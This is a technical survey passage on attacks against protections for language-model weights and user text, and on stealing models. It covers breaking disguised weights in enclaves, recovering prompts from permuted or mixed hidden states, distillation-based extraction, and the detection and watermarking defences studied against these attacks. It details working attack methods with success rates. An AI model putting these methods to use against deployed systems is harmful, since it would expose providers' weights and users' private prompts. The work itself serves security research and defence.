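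### Disguised weights on customers' devices

Some companies want to run their models on customers' devices, where the customer can read the memory. An enclave can keep the weights secret, but it may run a language model up to 50 times more slowly. Designers therefore keep the light computations in the enclave and send the large matrix multiplications to the device's ordinary graphics processor. The secret model is typically a fine-tuned version of a public one, so the attacker knows the base weights and wants the fine-tuned ones. This is the reverse of Spectral DeTuning.

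Some early designs sent part of the weights to the graphics processor undisguised because their designers assumed those weights were unimportant. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2023) examined designs of this kind in *No Privacy Left Outside*. *TEESlice* (2024) then tested five protection schemes on image classifiers against attackers who had a public pre-trained model. Under the best earlier defence, the attacker's copy was 3.85 times as accurate as one made by querying alone. The proposed fix keeps everything private in the enclave and offloads only weights that reveal nothing private. It lowered the ratio to 1.32 but requires extra training.

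Other designers disguise the offloaded weights. The enclave must then undo the disguise in every result, with far less work than the multiplication would take. In *Game of Arrows*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) found that all but one of the schemes they surveyed relied on changes that need little computation, mainly reordering the columns of a weight matrix or multiplying them by secret numbers. Earlier studies had tested such schemes by training a copy directly from the disguised weights. Wang and colleagues repeated this test, and the copies did little better than guessing.

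That test assumed the attacker did not use the public base model. Suppose the base model has columns (1, 2) and (3, 1), and fine-tuning changes them to (1, 2.1) and (3.1, 1). The disguise swaps the columns, then multiplies the new first column by 2 and the new second column by 10, giving (6.2, 2) and (10, 21). The second column still points in almost the same direction as (1, 2), so the attacker can match the two, as with STIP's reordered weights. In real models, the cosine distance between a fine-tuned column and its original averaged 0.0006, compared with 0.80 for the next closest column.

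The attack, called ArrowMatch, matches the columns this way and rescales each to the length of its public counterpart. It then queries the protected model to label a small dataset, less than 1 percent of the original amount of training data, and briefly trains the copy on it. Wang and colleagues tested the attack against five schemes on BERT, two sizes of GPT-2 and a vision transformer. For the largest model, GPT-2 XL, the copies scored between 94.7 and 95.2 percent on film-review sentiment, compared with 95.0 percent for a copy made from undisguised weights and 67.0 percent for one made from queries alone.

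Wang and colleagues proposed a repair, ArrowCloak, that also changes the columns' directions. For each column w, the enclave publishes

p · w + q · v

in a secret order. The numbers p and q differ for each column, while v is one secret vector shared by the whole matrix. Undoing this takes one extra matrix-vector product. GPT-2 XL needed 6.4 seconds per input on a test machine, compared with 23.3 seconds entirely inside the enclave. Against ArrowCloak, ArrowMatch did only 10 percent better than querying alone. Wang and colleagues also claimed that recovering the weights was as hard as Learning with Errors (LWE), a problem of solving linear equations with small random errors that underlies much of modern cryptography.

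Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure*, broke ArrowCloak without any queries. All the masks q · v point along the same line and together form by far the strongest pattern in the published matrix. The attacker subtracts the average column and takes the first singular vector, which was within 0.032 degrees of v in every layer checked. The attacker then removes that direction from both the public and the disguised columns. If v pointed along the third coordinate, for example, the attacker would ignore that coordinate and compare the others. The attacker then matches the columns, estimates p and q for each one, and undoes the disguise.

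This matched at least 99.92 percent of the columns correctly in six tests. The rebuilt BERT gave the same answer as the original on 99.5 percent of film-review inputs, and the rebuilt GPT-2 did so on 97.9 percent. The attack on BERT took about 12 seconds. Liu and colleagues did not test a language model larger than GPT-2, though their analysis predicts that v is easier to find in wider matrices.

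Liu and colleagues also found that the argument for ArrowCloak's hardness is backwards. Proving that ArrowCloak is as hard as LWE requires showing that anyone who can break ArrowCloak can also solve LWE. Wang and colleagues instead rewrote ArrowCloak's equation to look like an LWE problem, which would show at most that an LWE solver could break ArrowCloak. The rewritten equation also contains a scaling error, and its matrices do not meet LWE's requirement that they be random and independent. Wang and colleagues had supported their claim by checking that the changes from fine-tuning looked like Gaussian noise. Liu and colleagues built a model whose changes were Gaussian and still matched 99.9 percent of its columns.

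An obvious fix is to use many secret directions instead of one. Liu and colleagues tested this on BERT, whose weight matrices mostly have columns with 768 coordinates. The last column of the table compares the arithmetic needed to undo the masks with the arithmetic needed to do all the protected multiplications in the enclave.

| Secret directions | Columns matched | Agreement with the original | Enclave's extra work |
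|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 99.5% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 100% | 95.5% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 100% | 90.0% | 25% |
| 256 | 100% | 74.4% | 50% |
| 512 | 99.98% | 48.1% | 100% |

In the masked directions, the attacker can only fill in the public model's values, so the effects of fine-tuning there are lost. With 512 masked directions, agreement on this two-class task is no better than guessing. But the enclave then does as much work as if it had offloaded nothing, which removes the reason for using the graphics processor.

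*Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) describes systems that save time by building their noise from a fixed set of precomputed vectors. Because the set never changes, an attacker can cancel the noise and recover the secret permutations layer by layer, eventually exposing all the weights.

*LoRO* (Xiong, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes covering all the weights with a dense mask generated from low-rank factors. The paper reports that this slows inference by a factor of 1.49, compared with 112 for running the model in an enclave, and reduces stealing accuracy to 0.94 times the baseline. A low-rank mask could have the same weakness as ArrowCloak's, but Liu and colleagues attacked only ArrowCloak. *SLIM* (Wang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) proposes another design, arguing that existing schemes sacrifice either speed or security.

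All column-matching attacks need a public model close to the secret one. If a company trained its model from scratch, the attacker would have no such model to compare it with, and Wang and colleagues suggest that even the simple disguises may then be adequate. For models based on public weights, a graphics processor with its own enclave would make a disguise unnecessary, but mature support for such enclaves is still largely limited to recent Nvidia server hardware.

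## Recovering hidden states that have been permuted or mixed

The disguises in the previous section protected a company's weights. Someone who sends private text to an open model on rented hardware needs to protect the text instead, since the weights are already public. The hardware's operator could recover the text from plain hidden states with a method such as SIPIT. Several designs therefore give the untrusted processor only disguised hidden states that it can still compute on.

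### Permutations that also act on public weights

STIP applies a secret permutation π to the coordinates of each hidden state x and to the rows of the weight matrix W. The two permutations cancel, because (xπ)(πᵀW) = xW.

Suppose W has the rows (1, 4), (2, 0) and (5, 3), and the processor's copy has them in the order (5, 3), (1, 4), (2, 0). Anyone with the public W can see that the third row now comes first. If the processor receives the disguised state (7, 0.5, −2), its operator knows that the 7 belongs in third place and that the original state was (0.5, −2, 7). Real weight matrices have thousands of entries per row, so two rows are very unlikely to be identical and the match is unambiguous. For KV-Shield, the operator matches columns instead of rows.

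STIP is meant for private weights, where the operator has no original copy for comparison. But an attacker can also ignore the weights and attack the reordered hidden states directly.

### Matching shuffled states to tokens

In *Hidden No More*, Thomas, Zahran and colleagues (2025) recover prompts from hidden states one token at a time. Like SIPIT, their attack runs the model on candidate tokens and compares each resulting hidden state with the observed one. When the coordinates may have been permuted, the attacker sorts both vectors before comparing them.

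For example, suppose the observed state is (3.1, −1.2, 0.5), and two candidate tokens give (0.5, 3.1, −1.2) and (0.4, 2.8, −1.0). Sorting gives (−1.2, 0.5, 3.1) for both the observed state and the first candidate, and (−1.0, 0.4, 2.8) for the second, which is close but not an exact match. A state with 4,096 coordinates has about 10¹³⁰⁰⁰ possible orders. Designers of permutation schemes had cited such numbers as evidence of security, but this attacker doesn't need to find the order because they compare only sorted values.

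Shuffling the order of the tokens' hidden states adds little protection. In a decoder-only model, exactly one state depends on the first token alone, one on the first two, and so on. The attacker computes the state that each candidate first token would produce, compares it with all the shuffled states, sets the matching state aside, and continues with the second token.

An earlier version of the paper, *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs*, gives detailed results for attacks on six layers each of Gemma-2-2B-IT and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using 1,000 web texts of up to 50 tokens. The researchers shuffled the coordinates within each state separately, then shuffled the order of the states. The attack still recovered 99.0 to 99.9 percent of the texts perfectly for Gemma and 97.6 to 98.9 percent for Llama, depending on the layer. Recovering a 50-token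 prompt took about two minutes, because the model's own predictions narrowed the search to around 100 candidates per position. *Hidden No More* also reports success against several defences that add noise.

*PermLLM* (2024) uses this double shuffle for softmax and normalisation. For the linear steps, it uses secret sharing, which splits each number between two parties so that neither can read it alone. Thomas and colleagues call the scheme insecure because anyone who receives the shuffled values can recover the prompt. But Belikov and Fedotov consider it secure for open models, and they describe the recipient as the user, who already knows the prompt. If that is right, the attack shows that the shuffle hides almost nothing, but it doesn't give the provider the prompt.

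STIP and a related scheme, described in *CENTAUR* (2024), are more vulnerable because a party other than the user sees the reordered states. Both schemes withhold the embedding table from the server, which would need it to test candidate tokens. But in many models the embedding table is also the output matrix, which the server holds in reordered form. The server could also collect embeddings from users' requests. STIP therefore fails even when the original weights are secret.

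Centaur's designers had tried to break its permutation, once by looking for patterns and once by searching, and failed both times. Both schemes also relied on a theorem about distance correlation, a measure of statistical dependence. On average, a vector that has been randomly transformed and permuted has a lower distance correlation with the original than a single random weighted sum of the original's coordinates does. The designers assumed that nobody could reconstruct a vector from one such sum. Thomas and colleagues reply that an attacker with a list of candidate vectors only has to tell the candidates apart. For example, with weights of 0.3 and −1.1, the toy states (1, 2), (3, 1) and (4, 3) give −1.9, −0.2 and −2.1, which are easy to distinguish.

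### Secret mixing that stays the same

A stronger disguise replaces each row with a weighted sum of several rows, so that no row belongs to a single token. KV-Cloak does this to blocks of the KV cache. For a block V with one row per token, it stores

C = S · P · (V · M + Z)

S and M are secret rotations. Z is a marker with a single non-zero row, which the legitimate decoder uses. P shuffles the rows and is new for every block, but S, M and Z stay the same across many requests.

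In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) broke the scheme with prompts that repeat one token. In the first layer, a token's value vector doesn't depend on the tokens before it, so all the rows of V are equal and shuffling changes only the marker's position. The roughly 21 trillion possible shuffles of a 16-token block therefore produce only 16 different results, one for each position of the marker.

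Subtracting one result from another cancels the repeated values and leaves (sᵢ − sⱼ)zᵀ, where sᵢ and sⱼ are columns of S and z is the marker's row. From the 16 results, the attacker can compute z and S. The attacker also knows the repeated token's value vector from the public model and can use it to find M, because KV-Cloak's default M only rotates coordinates in fixed pairs. The attacker can then undo the mixing in other users' blocks and look up each recovered vector in a table of all tokens.

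Yi and colleagues' attack on KV-Cloak succeeded with a probe of 2,048 tokens in all 100 trials. Across eleven models and 3,000 real chat prompts, it recovered every token in every complete block. It did not recover the order of tokens within a block, and a language model that tried to restore the order put only 28.6 percent of tokens in the right position. The attacker needs read access to the cache and must send the probe while the victim's secrets are in use. When Yi and colleagues replaced the secrets, their estimates of the old ones recovered only 0.4 percent of the tokens. KV-Cloak's developers have confirmed the vulnerability.

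### Fresh mixing for every batch

GELO avoids this weakness by drawing a new mixing matrix A for every batch and sending out only U = AH, where each row of H is one token's hidden state. It does this for the attention projections, keeps the first few layers and the last one inside the enclave, and combines requests from several users in one batch.

An orthogonal A is convenient because its inverse is simply its transpose, and undoing it doesn't magnify rounding errors. But AᵀA is then the identity matrix, so

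UᵀU = HᵀAᵀAH = HᵀH

If the rows of H are the hidden states (1, 2) and (3, 1), and A has the rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), then U = AH has the rows (3, 2) and (1, −1). The operator can use U to compute UᵀU, which has the rows (10, 5) and (5, 5). This matrix equals HᵀH, since 1² + 3² = 10, 1 · 2 + 3 · 1 = 5 and 2² + 1² = 5.

The operator still doesn't know the two states, but UᵀU restricts them. In this example, any state (x, y) in the batch must lie on the ellipse 0.2x² − 0.4xy + 0.4y² = 1. Both true states do. For (4, 3), the left side equals 2, so that state can't be in the batch. An attacker who can compute candidate states from the public model can rule out wrong ones this way.

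The eigenvalues of UUᵀ also leak information because they equal those of HHᵀ, the matrix of inner products between tokens. In the example, both matrices have eigenvalues 13.1 and 1.9. An attacker can compare these values with those of candidate texts to identify the original. In a separate experiment on a variant of KV-Cloak, Yi and colleagues tried to pick the right 16-token block from 100 candidates using eigenvalues. They succeeded for 43 percent of Qwen blocks and 67 percent of Llama blocks, compared with 1 percent for guessing. GELO's batches are harder to identify this way because an attacker would need candidates for several users' texts at once.

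Belikov and Fedotov propose two remedies. The enclave can use a general invertible A, which takes longer to invert and can reduce precision. Or it can keep A orthogonal and add random "shield" rows to H before mixing, so the operator sees only the sum of HᵀH and the same product for the shields. They suggest making about 5 percent of the rows shields, each 4 to 10 times as long as an average hidden state.

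### Blind source separation

Recovering H from U alone is a blind source separation problem. The standard example is separating voices recorded by several microphones. Here each token's hidden state corresponds to a voice, each row of U to one microphone's recording, and each coordinate to a moment in time. A common method, independent component analysis (ICA), assumes that the sources are independent and not Gaussian. Mixtures tend to look more Gaussian than their sources, so ICA searches for the unmixing that makes the recovered sources least Gaussian.

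Suppose the sources are (1, 1, −1, −1) and (1, −1, 1, −1). Mixing them with a 45-degree rotation gives (1.41, 0, 0, −1.41) and (0, 1.41, −1.41, 0). Each mixture contains three different values. The attacker can rotate the pair until each contains only two, which recovers the sources up to order and sign. This wouldn't work for Gaussian sources, because every rotation of them is equally Gaussian.

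ICA needs a fixed mixture, and it has one within each batch, where the same A mixes all 4,096 coordinates. Belikov and Fedotov argue that changing A for every batch removes the fixed mixture, but it does so only across batches. This makes batches hard to combine, and their attempt with ten reached a cosine similarity of only about 0.2.

Their own tests confirm that ICA partly succeeds. They took hidden states from the tenth layer of Llama 2 7B and mixed 64 to 1,024 at a time. When they added Gaussian shields, these made up 5 percent of the rows. With no shields, or with shields whose norm matched that of an average state (scale 1), ICA reached a median cosine similarity of 0.42 to 0.53. At scale 1, with batches of at least 256, the 95th percentile was about 0.97 to 0.99, so ICA recovered about one state in twenty almost exactly. At scale 10, the 95th percentile stayed below 0.28. The medians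 are harder to interpret than the percentiles near 1, because the natural hidden states of different tokens can be fairly similar.

### Attacks with known rows

An operator can also be a customer, so the attacker's own text may end up in the same batch as a victim's. Belikov and Fedotov tested how much it helps the attacker to know the rows that come from its own text. Their attack estimates how the known rows entered the mixture, removes them, and runs ICA on the rest. The 95th percentile of similarity for the unknown rows fell from 0.34 with no known rows to about 0.2 with 100. It rose to between 0.37 and 0.41 with 240 known rows, which made up over 90 percent of the batch.

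The estimation step may explain why extra knowledge made the attack worse. The attack fits U using only the known rows, so it attributes to them anything the unknown rows share with them. In the 2 × 2 example, suppose the attacker knows (1, 2). The fit gives this state weights of 1.4 and −0.2 in the two rows of U, but the true weights are 0.6 and −0.8. Subtracting the fitted contribution leaves multiples of (2, −1), which is not the direction of the unknown state.

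If A is orthogonal, the attacker can instead solve aᵀU = (1, 2) for the weights a, which are exactly 0.6 and −0.8. Multiplying the known state by each weight and subtracting the result from the corresponding row of U leaves (2.4, 0.8) and (1.8, 0.6), both multiples of the unknown state (3, 1). In a larger batch, the unknown rows would still be mixed with one another, but the attacker would have a smaller problem to solve and undamaged data to work with. The reported test therefore underestimates how much known rows could help an attacker.

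The starting value of 0.34 also seems to conflict with the 0.97 to 0.99 from the previous experiment, since neither attack had any known rows. Belikov and Fedotov don't state what shielding they used for the 0.34, but the value is much closer to their results with strong shields, so the two experiments probably used different shielding.

Another comparison by Belikov and Fedotov makes the shields look stronger than they are. They measured how well the attack recovered the inner products between unknown tokens. With no known rows, the relative error was 1.41 in one set-up and 64.6 in another with strong shields. Guessing zero for every inner product would give a relative error of 1, so the attack did worse than that in both set-ups. The larger error mainly reflects the length of the shield vectors.

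### Learned attacks

Belikov and Fedotov also trained transformers with about 60 million parameters to attack the mixtures. In the easier task, the model had to detect which of a set of candidate texts had contributed to a batch. One test used weak shielding, with shields that made up 5 percent of the rows, resembled real hidden states and had a scale of 1. The model put 0.82 of its probability on the right texts, compared with 0.0625 by chance. With Gaussian shields at scale 10, the kind that defeated ICA, the figure was still 0.50.

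The defence did best against an attack that used Llama 2 to represent the candidate texts, which scored 0.07 when shields made up 1 to 14 percent of the rows at scales of 5 to 30. An attack that used a Qwen model scored 0.54 against the same shielding, which suggests that the Llama version failed to use information that was still present. Detecting a text could confirm that someone had submitted a particular document, but it doesn't reveal unknown content.

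In the harder task, the model had to reconstruct the individual hidden states. The score is the probability the model assigns to the correct state, and guessing scores about 0.065.

| Texts in the batch | Tokens per text | Shields | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 64 | None | 0.44 |
| 4 | 64 | Gaussian, scale 5 | 0.27 or 0.41 |
| 2 to 8 | 8 to 96 | Gaussian, scale 5 | 0.06 |
| 4 to 8 | 32 to 64 | None | 0.22 |
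| 16 to 32 | 8 to 16 | None | 0.11 |
| 32 to 64 | 4 to 8 | None | 0.07 |

Belikov and Fedotov conclude that mixing many texts protects more than shields do, because tokens from the same text are related and a model can learn to exploit this. The scores in the table support this conclusion, but they also depend heavily on the attacker's training. The two scores in the second row come from the same shielding with different training settings. The third row covers batches of many sizes, including four texts of 64 tokens, and the attack there did no better than guessing. That result doesn't make a user with a batch of that size any safer, because an attacker could use the model trained for the second row.

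### What remains visible after any mixing

GELO's designers ran all these tests themselves and state that they offer no cryptographic proof. Yi and colleagues mention GELO as a related design but did not attack it. Besides the failed attacks, the argument for GELO is that U alone cannot determine H, because for any invertible matrix R, the pair AR⁻¹ and RH gives the same U as A and H. This is true if H can be any matrix, but the rows of H are states that a public model computes from text, and hardly any choice of R would turn them into other such states.

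Mixing also preserves the span of the rows, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Suppose U has the rows (1, 1, 3) and (1, −1, −1). The state (1, 0, 1) could be in the batch because it is half their sum, but (1, 0, 2) could not because it isn't a weighted sum of them. In a batch of 512 tokens, the states span at most 512 of Llama 2 7B's 4,096 dimensions. In principle, an attacker could run the public model on every possible first token, keep those whose states lie in the span, and extend them one token at a time. Using a general A wouldn't prevent this. Shields would add dimensions to the span, but the true states would still lie in it.

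Belikov and Fedotov did not try this attack, so it is unclear how well it would work. Rounding would push the true states slightly outside the span. Natural hidden states vary mostly in a few directions, so the states of wrong tokens might also lie close to the span. A batch of at least 4,096 independent rows would block the attack, because the span would cover the whole space. In their benchmark, GELO added 33 percent to processing time with 4,096 rows and 20 percent with 512. The full slowdown could be much larger, since an unoptimised prototype that sent the work to other graphics processors ran at less than a fifth of normal speed, mostly because of data transfer.

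Fresh mixing may also protect less across batches than its designers claim. They argue that other batches add no information, but they assume that the hidden states in different batches are independent. If the same state occurs in two batches of 512, it lies in the span of each batch, and two such spans in 4,096 dimensions would normally share nothing else. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* describes a similar attack, which intersects vector spaces to break other schemes. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, also exploit repetition, by combining several differently disguised copies of the same secret weights.

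After Belikov and Fedotov removed the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text, only about 0.15 percent of their 10 million states were exact repeats. They expect caching to handle the most frequent ones. But their data consisted of separate web texts, and a chat service that reprocesses the whole conversation at every turn would produce far more repeats.

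## Copying a model's behaviour without recovering its weights

Functional extraction works even when the interface returns only text. The attacker prompts the target model, saves its answers, and trains a substitute to answer the same way.

### Training a substitute

The attacker collects pairs of a prompt x and the target's answer y, then adjusts the substitute's weights to make those answers more likely. In the simplest version, training minimises

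−Σ log q(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

where q is the probability that the substitute gives to each token of the answer. The attacker usually starts from a public pretrained model, so the answers only have to teach it what the target does differently.

Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, showed that the prompts used to copy a model need not make sense. Their targets were versions of BERT-large trained for four tasks. One set of queries consisted of random words, and another used text from Wikipedia. For the question-answering tasks, they built each question from random words of the passage, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. They sent as many queries as the target had training examples.

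| Task | Target's score | Copy from random words | Copy from Wikipedia text | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film-review sentiment | 93.1 | 90.1 | 91.4 | $62 |
| Relation between two sentences | 85.8 | 76.3 | 77.8 | $388 |
| Questions about a passage | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | $115 |
| Yes/no questions | 76.1 | Training failed | 66.8 | $5 |

The scores are percentages of correct answers, except in the third row, which uses F1, a 100-point measure of overlap with the correct answer. Always giving the more common answer would score 62.1 on the yes/no task, so the copy's score there is less impressive than it looks. With 50 times as many queries, at a cost of $516, the copy reached 72.7.

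Hiding the target's probabilities did little to prevent copying. When the three classifiers returned only a label, the copies made from Wikipedia text lost at most 0.8 points. Starting the copy from a publicly pretrained model mattered much more. A small question-answering network without a pretrained language model scored 79.5 when it learned from the target's answers to real questions, but only 58.9 with the Wikipedia queries.

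### Agreement without matching weights

A copy's weights need not resemble the target's. Krishna and colleagues also copied the BERT question-answering model into XLNet, a different pretrained model with unrelated weights, using the same Wikipedia queries. The XLNet copy scored 89.2, compared with 86.1 for the BERT copy.

Agreement is also weak evidence that one model was copied from another, because two models that both answer correctly will agree whatever their origin. Krishna and colleagues trained five question-answering targets that differed only in their random seed. On ordinary test questions, these models agreed with one another at 90.4 F1, while the Wikipedia-based copy agreed with its target at 86.6 F1.

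Unusual inputs show the differences between models more clearly. On new queries made from Wikipedia text, the copy and its target agreed at 59.2 F1, even though the copy had learned from queries of this kind. The independently trained targets agreed with each other at 53.0 F1. The copy had therefore learned a little of its target's particular behaviour, but was far from functionally equivalent to it.

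### Six attacks on a large language model

Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, compared six ways of copying a model that returns only text. The target was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, and each copy started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each attack had 1,000 queries. Most prompts came from real chat conversations, and the rest from public question sets on mathematics, science and general knowledge.

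The table gives average accuracy on six public tests. Similarity is the BERTScore between the copy's answers and the target's on 3,000 other prompts, which is 1 for identical texts and around 0 for unrelated ones. Repetition is the share of four-word sequences in an answer that repeat earlier ones.

| Attack | How the copy learns | Accuracy | Similarity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeqKD | Imitates full answers | 61.1% | 0.337 | 0.124 |
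| Model Leeching | Imitates only the final answer, cut out of the response | 61.1% | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| QEDKS | Imitates full answers to template and follow-up questions | 59.1% | 0.349 | 0.119 |
| SODA | Learns to prefer the target's answers to a SeqKD copy's | 61.1% | 0.338 | 0.122 |
| LoRD | Compares its own attempts, guided by the target's answer | 57.4% | 0.289 | 0.188 |
| GAD | Tries to fool a network that tells its answers from the target's | 55.8% | 0.148 | 0.563 |

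The more elaborate training methods brought little or no benefit over plain imitation. Model Leeching matched SeqKD's accuracy but sounded nothing like the target.

More queries didn't reliably help either. As the number of queries rose from 100 to 10,000, SeqKD's accuracy stayed between 60.5 and 61.1 percent, while its similarity to the target fell from 0.343 to 0.139 and its answers became much more repetitive. Liu and colleagues don't report how the 8-billion-parameter model scored before training, but it probably had most of that ability already, since SeqKD's accuracy barely changed with more queries. Accuracy is therefore a poor measure here of how much the attack extracted from the target.

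### Copying one narrow ability

An attacker may want to copy only one of a large model's skills. Developers often use language models as judges to grade other models' answers, and Sun and colleagues designed JudgeStealer to copy this ability. Their targets included GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their main substitute models had only 1 to 1.7 billion parameters.

A judge can score one answer, compare two, or rank several. JudgeStealer requests only scores and derives comparisons and rankings from them. If the target scores three answers to the same question 8, 6 and 3 out of 10, the attacker also obtains three comparisons and a ranking without further queries. This works because capable judges are fairly consistent. Comparisons derived from scores matched the judges' direct comparisons 88.7 percent of the time on average.

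The attack also favours queries that differ from earlier ones, leave the current copy uncertain, or expose the copy's biases. To find biases, it pads an answer with empty phrases or swaps the order of two answers, then checks whether the copy's judgement changes. Training gives partial credit for scores near the target's, so a 7 counts as a smaller error than a 2 when the target gave an 8.

Across many settings, the copies' highest accuracy was 73.3 percent on scores, 87.0 percent on comparisons and 71.6 percent on rankings. The comparison figure is close to the 88.7 percent expected from a perfect copy of the scores. In one test with an OpenAI target, the copy's score was within one point of the target's for 59 percent of answers, compared with 49 percent for the strongest earlier method.

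### When theory guarantees a copy

Theorists have studied which language models an attacker could always copy efficiently. Liu and Moitra (2024), in *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model*, treat a model as a probability distribution over texts of a fixed length. Cutting the texts at a given position defines a matrix with one column for each possible beginning and one row for each possible continuation. Each entry is the probability of that continuation after that beginning. The model has rank S if this matrix has rank at most S for every cut position.

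Suppose a text can continue in four ways. Their probabilities are 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1 after the beginning A, 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4 after B, and 0.3, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2 after C. The probabilities for C are two thirds of A's plus one third of B's, so the matrix with these three columns has rank two. An attacker who knows the probabilities for A and B and these two fractions can continue C without learning its probabilities separately.

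Liu and Moitra's attacker makes conditional queries, submitting a beginning and receiving one random continuation. At each position, their algorithm finds a small set of beginnings whose columns can be combined to give every other column, and it learns how to update the combination after each new token. Small errors in these steps would multiply over a long text, so the algorithm corrects the distribution at every token by solving an optimisation problem.

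Liu and Moitra prove that the algorithm can make the copy's distribution as close to the target's as the attacker likes. The number of queries and the running time grow polynomially with the rank, the vocabulary size, the text length and the required precision. An earlier result needed an extra condition on the target. Their theorem covers every hidden Markov model, an older kind of language model that moves between a fixed number of internal states, but nobody has shown that it covers a transformer.

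A matrix of logits is more likely to have low rank than a matrix of probabilities. *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* builds one with a row for each beginning of a text and a column for each pair of a continuation and a next token. Each entry is the centred logit of that token after the beginning followed by the continuation. The model's narrow output layer limits the rank of the logits for the token right after each beginning, but that limit doesn't apply to the whole matrix, which also covers later tokens.

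The paper measured such matrices for five open models from the OLMo, Llama, Mamba and Gemma families, using up to 10,000 beginnings and 10,000 continuations taken from real text. The i-th singular value fell roughly in proportion to i^(−α). A fixed rank is enough for a given relative error, however large the matrix grows, if α is above 0.5, but the necessary rank grows with the matrix if α is below 0.5. OLMo-7B had an α of about 0.54, just above the threshold, while an untrained OLMo-1B had 0.37.

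This structure allowed the researchers to continue a prompt by combining OLMo-1B's logits for unrelated, nonsensical prompts. The resulting predictions were closer to the model's own than those of an earlier training checkpoint were. But to find the right combination, the researchers first had to query the model on the real prompt followed by nonsense. They suggested that another model might supply the combination instead, but did not test this.

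*Provably Learning from Modern Language Models via Low Logit Rank* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) proves that an attacker with access to logits can efficiently copy any model whose logit matrix is close enough to low rank. Random samples alone would not be enough, because even a model of logit rank two can contain a pattern that researchers believe is computationally hard to learn from such samples. The copy is equivalent to a simple recurrent network that multiplies its hidden state by a matrix determined by the latest token, so it contains none of the target's attention or feed-forward weights. A simplified version of the algorithm, applied to an 8-million-parameter story model, produced readable but odd stories, such as one about a baby bear who "soundly looked down the newspaper".

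The theorem requires the error of the best rank-d approximation to shrink at least as fast as 1/d^C for some large constant C. Golowich and colleagues measured a much slower rate, about 1/d^0.1, on a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model. Ignoring constant factors, reaching an error of 0.01 would take a rank of 10 if the error shrank as 1/d², but a rank of 10²⁰ at the measured rate.

The theorem also assumes that the attacker can get all the logits after any sequence of tokens, whereas OpenAI's chat interface lists at most 20 logprobs. Liu and Moitra's theorem uses random continuations, which are closer to what a text API returns, but it requires low rank in the probabilities. Even a polynomial number of queries can be impractical, since the square of a 100,000-token vocabulary is 10 billion.

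### Detecting the queries

A provider could try to recognise an attacker's queries and return random answers to them. Krishna and colleagues trained classifiers to tell real task inputs from their Wikipedia-based queries, with 99.3 percent accuracy on sentence pairs and 98.8 percent on questions about a passage. On sentence pairs, accuracy fell to 87.4 percent when the fake queries were real examples with their words shuffled. An honest customer with an unusual question could also receive a random answer.

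Liu and colleagues tested three detectors on batches of 50 queries from two attacks, QEDKS and SeqKD. MMD, which compares the overall mix of queries with normal traffic, and SEAT, which looks for pairs of similar queries, both flagged every QEDKS batch. QEDKS is easy to recognise because it expands three starting questions into nearly a thousand templates and follow-ups. SeqKD sends ordinary prompts, and MMD flagged none of its batches while SEAT flagged 5 percent. The third detector, PRADA, flagged 5 percent of SeqKD batches and no QEDKS batches.

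The false-alarm rates are very uncertain because they come from only four honest batches, of which PRADA flagged one and the other detectors flagged none. A detector that wrongly flagged half of all honest batches would still pass all four about 6 percent of the time. MMD and PRADA also use cutoffs set at the 95th percentile of normal traffic, so each should flag roughly one honest batch in twenty.

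### Making the answers less useful

Other defences change the text the attacker trains on. Antidistillation sampling (ADS) uses gradients from a stand-in model to steer the target towards tokens that would make the text worse training material. DOGe retrains the target's output layer for the same purpose, and Trace Rewriting rewrites each finished answer. For these tests, Liu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct as the target and Qwen2.5-7B as the starting point for the copies. The table shows the change in the copy's accuracy, in percentage points.

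| Defence | SeqKD | QEDKS | SODA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADS | −0.8 | −3.5 | +0.6 |
| DOGe | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.2 |
| Trace Rewriting | −0.3 | −0.8 | −0.6 |

Only Trace Rewriting reduced accuracy under all three attacks, and always by less than one point. Such a small difference may not mean much, because two undefended SeqKD copies of the Llama target in the same benchmark, each made with 1,000 queries, scored 61.1 and 58.3 percent in separate experiments. Liu and colleagues also don't report whether the altered answers were worse for ordinary users.

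Letting a model decline to answer is a form of protection that takes less effort. Krishna and colleagues attacked a question-answering model trained to recognise unanswerable questions, and it declined 97.2 percent of the random-word queries. A copy trained on its responses scored 26.6 F1 on answerable questions, compared with the target's 82.1. With Wikipedia-based queries, the copy scored 67.6, and an attacker could improve the training data by discarding the refusals.

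### Proving that a copy was stolen

A provider can instead plant evidence in its answers. Krishna and colleagues gave deliberately wrong answers to 0.1 percent of queries and kept a record of them. When the task was labelling sentence pairs, a copy trained for ten passes over these answers repeated 87.2 percent of the false labels, compared with 2.8 percent for a copy trained without them. The method would also give honest users one wrong answer in a thousand. The provider must be able to query the suspected copy, so the method doesn't work if the thief keeps the copy private.

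The three marking methods in the 2026 benchmark hide a statistical pattern in a model's answers. None left a reliable trace in the copied models across attacks. One method, Radioactivity, gives a p-value, the probability of seeing a pattern at least this strong by chance. For QEDKS, the p-value was about 3 · 10⁻⁸ whether or not the answers were marked. A provider relying on it could accuse someone whose model was never trained on marked answers.

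Attackers can also paraphrase the answers before training or translate them into French and back. Doing so weakened Radioactivity's signal in SeqKD copies, but the signal was not statistically significant even before these changes. Translation also reduced the copy's accuracy from 58.1 to 48.6 percent.

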